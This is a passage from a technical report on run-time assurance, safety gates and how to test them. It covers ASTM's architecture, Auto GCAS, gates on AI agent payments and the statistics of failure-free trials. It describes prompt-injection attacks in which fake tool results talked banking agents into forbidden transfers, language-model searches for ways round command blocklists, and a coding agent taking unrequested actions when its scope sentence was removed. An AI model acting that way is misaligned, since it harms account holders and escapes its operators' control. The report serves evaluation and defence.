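The switch must always have exactly one source of output, which rules out a gate that only blocks commands. The Recovery Function must have its command ready when the switch selects it.

ASTM also separates two limits. Crossing the inner one triggers the recovery, and crossing the outer one means the system has failed. For the vehicle, the inner limit would be a gap of 35.7 metres and the outer limit would be a collision. After crossing the inner limit, the aircraft may return to normal or continue safely under the Recovery Function for the rest of the flight. The designer must measure or calculate every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

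The most useful requirement is probably the one on coverage. The designer works out the conditions in which at least one monitor is known to work, and the conditions in which at least one recovery function is. The system's coverage is the overlap:

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

If the vehicle's braking is proven on dry roads and its distance sensor in clear weather, the system covers only dry roads in clear weather. ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage. That coverage can also have gaps, so a machine may be safe in two situations but unprotected on the way from one to the other.

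The standard warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. It sets out requirements and good practice but contains no evidence of how many accidents they prevent.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide some evidence from actual use. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as an example of its architecture, with the pilot as the untrusted component because even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. The safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021)). The pilot gets control back once the aircraft's path is clear of the terrain.

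*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of that year, when installation had only just begun.

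The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because the two pages were written at different times. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one case in which a trainee lost consciousness under high acceleration and the system pulled the aircraft up.

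This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the aircraft and the danger were real. But both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and for each save someone had to judge that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The counts also don't include flying hours or needless activations, so we can't calculate a rate from them. The laboratory claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths, but a dozen saves are too few to confirm that.

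The F-16 also has an unusually good fallback in pulling up, because the sky above it is nearly always empty. A car has no direction that is so reliably clear. Pulling up could still take an aircraft towards another one, and Weber describes a combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft. ASTM requires a component that settles conflicts when several monitors recommend different recoveries.

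### A proposal with five gears

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) proposes a more gradual arrangement for both software agents and robots. The system gives each agent one of five "gears", which determine what it may do, instead of switching between two controllers. The gears' labels (obs, sug, plan, exec and int) suggest a progression from observing and suggesting to planning and executing. Whether an action is released also depends on its estimated usefulness, and certain events trigger a fallback.

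The gears control single actions, and a second layer above them controls how much autonomy the agents have overall. This layer has four states, called stable, meta, assisted and regulated. For groups of robots, the design also has agents agree before an action and adds rules for when they meet in a shared space.

Ramaswamy and Wang prove several properties for a single agent, including that its actions are safe, that it eventually stabilizes and that the fallback is complete. For groups of agents, they prove that no collisions occur if their stated assumptions hold, but a robot arm that stops more slowly than the model predicts could still hit its neighbour.

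They tested the design on a model of an assembly cell with three UR5 robot arms, in 10,000 randomized episodes. It detected 99.6 per cent of anomalies, compared with 2.1 per cent for a single-agent version, and detected them 3.5 times as fast. To choose realistic fault sizes, they used NIST's *Degradation Measurement of Robot Arm Position Accuracy*, which compares a UR5 arm's intended and actual positions at different temperatures, loads and speeds.

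The gap between 99.6 and 2.1 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline misses 98 per cent of anomalies and almost any working detector would beat it. The paper's abstract also gives no false-alarm rate. A detection rate is hard to judge without one, since a program that raised an alarm in every episode would detect 100 per cent of anomalies. The NIST data make the size of the position errors realistic, but they don't cover a person stepping into the cell or a planner issuing a dangerous command. As of its July 2026 version, the paper had not been submitted to a journal.

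*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that detecting a problem provides only diagnostic evidence unless a response is available and timely. It recommends reporting failed handovers, unavailable fallbacks, unnecessary interventions and the work lost through caution. For the gear design, the important measurement would be how often the arms reached a safe state in time. Moving an agent to a lower gear limits what it may do next, but an arm that is already swinging still needs a controller to stop it.

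### Wrong models and wrong readings

The recoverable region is only as accurate as the model of the machine used to calculate it. On a wet road the vehicle might brake at 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, and would need 2 + 50 = 52 metres to stop. If the gate still acted at 35.3 metres, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 11.5 metres per second.

The simplest remedy is to assume the worst braking the vehicle could plausibly have, but on dry roads the gate would then intervene about 17 metres too early. It is better to estimate the grip while driving and use the cautious value only when the estimate is unreliable. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that measures how uncertain the machine's behaviour is and can trigger the switch to the fallback by itself. Its fallback is also designed to tolerate some physical faults. Foo notes that when no precise model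 exists, as in some chemical plants, engineers may have to find the recoverable region by experiment.

Barrier functions depend on the model in the same way. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to errors in the equations of motion. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints if disturbances stay below a known limit. A learned program can approximate the filter to save time, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version.

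The optimisation may also have no solution. On the wet road, the inequality can require braking of 5.8 metres per second squared when the tyres can deliver only 4. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance where a solution exists, but only for machines whose equations are linear. Other designs need a default, such as full braking, for when there is no solution.

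Sensor errors cause similar problems. If the distance sensor reads 5 metres too high, the gate acts when the true gap is 30.7 metres instead of 35.7, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7.5 metres per second. The fallback can't prevent the collision because the gate calls it too late.

ASTM's Input Manager compares readings with each other and with known physical behaviour. If the measured gap jumps from 36 to 46 metres in one 20-millisecond round, the obstacle would have to be moving away at 500 metres per second, so the reading must be wrong. A sensor that drifts slowly would pass this test, so detecting the drift requires a second sensor with a different evidence lineage.

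### Needless takeovers and repeated switching

An unnecessary emergency stop can cause an accident if another car is close behind. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* gives the example of a robot that freezes mid-task. Frequent checks make needless stops more common. At 50 checks a second, the gate runs 180,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks would cause a needless stop about every five and a half hours.

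ASTM asks designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and set the inner limit accordingly. Air Combat Command requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Intervening late reduces needless takeovers but leaves less room for errors in the model. Better sensors and stronger fallbacks each allow later intervention with the same margin. Requiring several alarms in a row also reduces needless takeovers caused by random noise, but the vehicle loses another 0.4 metres with each extra round.

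Noise can also make the gate switch back and forth. If the gap is close to 35.7 metres and the readings vary by half a metre, control could change several times a second, with a jolt each time. ASTM tells designers to prevent such "chattering" and any harmful jolt at a handover.

The usual remedy is different limits for taking over and handing back. The vehicle's gate might take over at 35.7 metres but return control only when the vehicle has at least 10 metres more than it needs to stop. If the obstacle stays where it is, the vehicle will usually stop before reaching that margin. The gate then needs a separate rule for a standing vehicle, such as allowing a slow manoeuvre around the obstacle, or the fallback would never give up control. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control only when the machine is both safe and stable. For barrier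 functions, Xu and colleagues give conditions under which the corrected command changes gradually with the machine's state.

### When no safe state is known

Stopping isn't always safe. A vehicle that brakes on a tram crossing avoids the car in front but may be hit by the tram. If the tram arrives in four seconds, the fallback must reach a safe state before then, not just eventually. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticize existing fallback designs for ignoring such deadlines.

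The best solution is to check before the vehicle enters the crossing. The gate should let it enter only if there is enough free road on the far side for it to clear the crossing. Otherwise, the vehicle waits in front of the crossing, where stopping is still safe. The same rule applies to any machine that can choose whether to enter a situation where it would have no safe fallback.

If someone bumps into a walking humanoid robot, the robot can't safely freeze with one foot in the air. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether the robot can still regain its balance. An earlier method raised the alarm in more than 86 per cent of harmless states, which would have made it useless in practice. Under the strongest pushes, the new monitor gave a confident warning an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's body hit the ground.

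Once a fall is unavoidable, the aim is to limit the harm, for instance by making the robot fall away from people. ASTM suggests choosing the recovery with the lowest risk when several are available. Half a second may be enough for the robot to bend its knees and turn, but the 0.58-second warning is an average, so the engineer has to plan for shorter warnings too.

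## Testing a gate and judging the evidence

A well-designed gate can still contain a wrong constraint or leave a way around it, so whoever decides whether to accept it needs test results. Sellers are most likely to quote the result that no harmful action got through, which is not enough because a gate that refuses everything achieves it too.

### Measures that expose a useless gate

Suppose the shop tests several gates on the same 1,000 proposed refunds, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad:

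| Gate | Bad refunds paid | Good refunds paid | Good refunds refused | Good refunds deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Strict | 1 | 99 | 801 | 0 |
| Balanced | 2 | 860 | 10 | 30 |

These counts give four measures:

| Measure | Calculation | None | Refuses everything | Strict | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commits per task | Bad refunds paid / all proposals | 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
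| Unsafe commits per executed action | Bad refunds paid / all refunds paid | 10% | Undefined | 1% | 0.23% |
| Wrongful refusals | Good refunds refused / all good refunds | 0% | 100% | 89% | 1.1% |
| Safe coverage | Good refunds paid without a person / all proposals | 90% | 0% | 9.9% | 86% |

A gate that never makes a payment scores best on the first measure. The strict gate also scores better than the balanced one, although one in every 100 of its payments is wrong. Published figures need the same care. The portfolio that Zheng and colleagues tested made unsafe commits in 1.9 per cent of tasks, but it acted in only about 40 per cent of them, so nearly 5 per cent of its executed actions were unsafe.

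Unsafe commits per task also depend on how many bad proposals the test contains. The balanced gate approves 2 per cent of bad refunds. If only one real proposal in 1,000 is bad, that comes to 2 unsafe commits per 100,000 tasks, a hundredth of the rate in the test. A buyer should therefore also ask for the approval rate among bad proposals.

Wrongful refusals add up over a long task. If a gate wrongly refuses 1 per cent of good actions, independently of each other, a 50-step task has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of running without interruption. To leave 95 per cent of such tasks uninterrupted, the rate has to be about 0.1 per cent. In practice refusals tend to cluster, so fewer tasks would be interrupted, but those would be interrupted repeatedly.

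A buyer needs to know both the median delay a gate adds and the delay for the slowest requests. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a gate that runs as an online service, and at most 77 milliseconds for 99 per cent of requests. These times exclude the customer's own network connection. Running the check locally took longer, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because of the overhead of a separate Python process.

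The last measure is the share of sinks covered. If the shop's agent can issue card refunds, bank transfers and gift vouchers, and only card refunds must pass the gate, the share is one in three. A low error rate on card refunds then gives little assurance about the agent's actions as a whole. The tester should also count unsafe commits in the sinks' own records, not in the gate's log.

### The tests in order

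The shop should set its pass marks before testing. It can run the first five tests on a copy of the system with a dummy payment service. It should test for routes around the gate first, because the other results matter less if the agent can avoid the gate.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory of routes | Tries to cause each effect without the gate, from the agent's machine and with its keys | Every sink refuses |
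| 2. Injected faults | Makes one constraint false, then several, then corrupts a fact that the gate trusts | Bad proposals stop and good ones still pass |
| 3. Forced races | Pauses the gate after its last check, changes a fact, and lets it continue | The sink refuses the outdated action |
| 4. Loss of the register | Stops the register at each stage of a refund and restarts it | No payment is repeated or missing from the record |
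| 5. Overload | Sends more proposals than the gate can handle | Proposals wait or fail, and none goes through unchecked |
| 6. Replay of recorded decisions | Gives a new version old proposals, with the facts as they were | Somebody can explain every changed verdict |
| 7. Trial running without enforcement | Lets the gate judge live proposals without blocking any | Wrongful refusals and delay stay within the pass marks |

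Some of the injected changes should be harmless. Zheng and colleagues made about half of the changes in their fault tests harmless, so a policy could not score well by refusing whenever something had changed. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds single faults, combined faults and a case in which the trusted evidence is wrong. A gate may well fail that last case, but the buyer then learns which facts need extra protection.

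A perfect score on prepared faults is limited evidence that a gate works. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* reports a test of 29 hazardous cases, in which four versions of a system committed 29, 26, 22 and 0 unsafe actions. The full version, which committed none, confirmed a violation in 22 cases and withheld the action in the other seven for different reasons, such as being unable to establish a fact. The paper describes the zero as showing that the implementation agrees with its specification, and gives no detection rate for faults that the designers did not anticipate.

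To test for races, a deliberate pause between the check and the action is better than random timing, which may miss that interval. The tester should also send two refunds at once when only one fits within the daily limit. The register test should cover both a crash and a restore from an old backup, because the backup may list a used approval as unused.

Refusals can cause overload. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed contest data in which agents requested a forbidden payment in 4,960 runs. Those runs produced 9,385 requests, because agents often tried again after a refusal. A load test with one request per task would miss these repeats.

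Replay is a fair way to compare two versions on a single decision. It can't show how the rest of a task would have gone, because an agent that received a different verdict might have done something else.

During a trial run, the gate judges real proposed refunds but doesn't block any, so the existing protection must stay in place. If someone checks a sample of the verdicts, the trial can measure how often the gate would wrongly refuse real customers. Ordinary traffic contains few bad proposals, so even after a month without problems, the shop still needs to inject faults to test whether the gate catches them. After the trial, the shop can enforce the gate's verdicts on a small share of refunds before extending enforcement to the rest.

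### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a gate fails in a fraction p of cases. The probability of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 216 trials without a failure, the gate could still fail in up to 1.4 per cent of cases. Showing that it fails at most once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then repair the gate, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

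At 1,000 proposals a day, the shop would collect 30,000 in a month. But if only 1 per cent are bad, it would have tested the gate on 300 bad proposals, and the bound on the gate's chance of approving a bad one would be 1 per cent.

The formula assumes independent trials. Tests often come in groups that share a task, a template or an attacker, and trials within a group are correlated, much like checks that share a source. With m trials per group and a correlation of ρ within groups, the effective number of trials is

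n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the 216 trials fall into 12 groups of 18 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 17 × 0.1 = 2.7:

| Correlation within groups | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 216 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

The live test by Zheng and colleagues had this structure, with 216 episodes in 12 groups. They give a bound of 1.4 per cent for the full atomic guard and describe it as adjusted for the groups, but it equals the unadjusted 3/216. Because there were no failures, the tester can't estimate the correlation within groups from the data and has to assume a value. A cautious reader would use a bound of nearly 4 per cent or higher.

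The case in the last row of the table occurs in practice. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* reports 2,160 runs, 360 for each of six designs. Each design ran on ten variants of each of 36 scenario families, and the ten variants in a family always had the same outcome. For a design with no failures, the data therefore support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 8 per cent, not the 0.8 per cent that 360 independent runs would give. The paper treats the family counts as its main result for this reason.

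These bounds apply only to cases like those in the test. An attacker who finds one request that works will send it again, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 among ordinary requests is a poor guide to the losses from a deliberate attack.

### Reading a machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible order of events in a model, including races that no tester thought to force. When a program such as Lean accepts a proof, a buyer can be fairly confident that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. The buyer still has to read these and check whether they hold for the installed system.

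The buyer should first ask whether the proof is complete, because Lean allows an author to leave a step unfinished or add an unproved axiom. The checker for *TrustBound* (2026), which is about payments started by AI agents, rejects both and allows only two of Lean's standard axioms. It also removes eight premises one at a time, such as the rule that the system must record a payment before granting permission for it, and the proof fails each time.

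This test shows that the proof uses each premise. It doesn't show that the premises are true of the running service, and another proof might not need all of them. Santos-Grueiro's counterexamples are more informative about whether an assumption is needed, because they show that the conclusion can be false when it fails.

Each assumption needs its own evidence:

| Assumption in the proof | Separate evidence |
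|---|---|
| Every action passes the gate | The inventory of routes, and a comparison of the sinks' records with the register |
| The check and the effect are one step | Forced races on the actual database |
| The policy includes every relevant condition | Managers' verdicts on invented cases, and reviews of committed actions |
| The program behaves like the model | A comparison of recorded runs with the model |
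| A used permission stays used | Crashes and restored backups |
| Nobody can forge an approval | An inspection of the keys and the signing code |

*TrustBound* treats the fourth row as a separate question and checks the service's recorded histories against the model. For the first row, Uchibeke concedes that the algorithm alone is not enough.

### The fall from 74.6 per cent to zero

*Before the Tool Call* reports results for one gate from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6 per cent to zero. The hardest level had a prize of 5,000 dollars, which nobody won in 879 attempts. Rashidi (2026) repeats the success rates in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers.

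The gate was in place at both levels, so this is not a comparison of an agent with and without a gate:

| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy allowed | Payments to anyone, with high limits | No payments at all |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

At the easiest level, the agent requested no transfer in 202 of the attempts. It requested one in the other 586, and the gate allowed 581 of these requests and refused 5. Seven further wins date from before the gate was fully connected. The 74.6 per cent therefore consists almost entirely of payments the policy permitted.

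At the hardest level, the agent's permissions included no payment capability and its limit was 0 dollars. One passage in the March paper instead describes this policy as allowing transfers to approved recipients within limits. The September follow-up resolves the discrepancy by listing the capability as empty, and Uchibeke there calls the zero at this level "structural rather than empirical". This gate refuses everything, so its perfect score confirms only that the refusals worked. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups of attackers may have differed.

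The September study is a much better test. It replayed 4,371 of the contest's attacks against 14 models, with and without the gate. At the three middle levels, the policy allowed payments to some recipients but not others:

| Middle levels | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 (0.18%) | 0 |

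In 68,970 pairs of runs with the same model, attack and form of replay, the counts were 105 and 0. The gate clearly enforced its list of recipients while other payments continued. But the failure rate without the gate was 0.18 per cent rather than 74.6 per cent.

Attackers caused most of these failures by writing a fake tool result into their message, claiming that the agent had already verified the recipient. This fooled seven of the 14 models at least once. The gate compared the actual recipient with its list, so the fake result made no difference.

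The zero result needs the same correction for groups as before. If the 69,297 runs were independent, the upper bound would be 0.0043 per cent. But the attacks came from only 790 contest sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of the 140 failures. Uchibeke therefore quotes 3/790, or 0.38 per cent per session, about 90 times as high.

Every request came from an attack, so the study doesn't show how often the gate would wrongly refuse honest customers. It also doesn't establish that the 25,370 runs with payments were harmless, because an approved recipient can still receive money for a false reason. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the gate, and has released the data and analysis script so others can recalculate the results.

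### What researchers seldom test

Rashidi's survey repeats the 74.6 per cent figure without mentioning that the strict policy allowed no payments. Rashidi checked each paper's title, authors and main claim against its abstract page, and the abstract for the source of this figure describes the policy only as "restrictive". A buyer should check important figures against the full paper.

The survey is still useful for the gaps it finds in work from 2023 to 2026 on what happens when an AI coding agent's decisions reach a computer. Most of the designs it covers were tested only against attacks that their own authors constructed. None of the five papers on isolating agents or the six on access control compares its design with one from the other group on a shared test. A buyer therefore can't tell from these papers whether a gate would stop more attacks than a sandbox, or whether the two together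 would be better than either alone.

Attacks collected by other people can give very different results. In one study in the survey, researchers gathered 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, used a language model to look for ways around them, and confirmed the bypasses by running them. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists were vulnerable. According to Rashidi, no isolation or access-control paper in the survey tested its own design against these bypasses, although doing so would need no new infrastructure.

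The access-control papers also assume that whoever wrote the policy made no mistakes. The shop can test this by planting an error in a new rule, such as an extra zero in a limit, and checking whether reviewers find the error.

Another neglected problem is an action that the policy permits but nobody requested. A benchmark in the survey tested coding agents on 500 harmless scenarios in roughly 7,500 runs. Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed the sentence that stated the authorized scope. In the shop, an agent might answer a question about a delivery date and also refund the postage. If the refund satisfied every constraint, the gate would commit it. To detect such actions, the tester has to compare each effect with the customer's request as well as the policy.

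Rashidi acknowledges that the search was not exhaustive and that several categories contain a single paper. The gaps are also inferred from missing citations and comparisons, so relevant tests may exist elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues and Santos-Grueiro each compared several safeguards on identical cases, but both wrote the cases themselves. A buyer can ask the seller to run the gate on an outside set of attacks, and should add ordinary requests from the shop's own records so the test also measures wrongful refusals.
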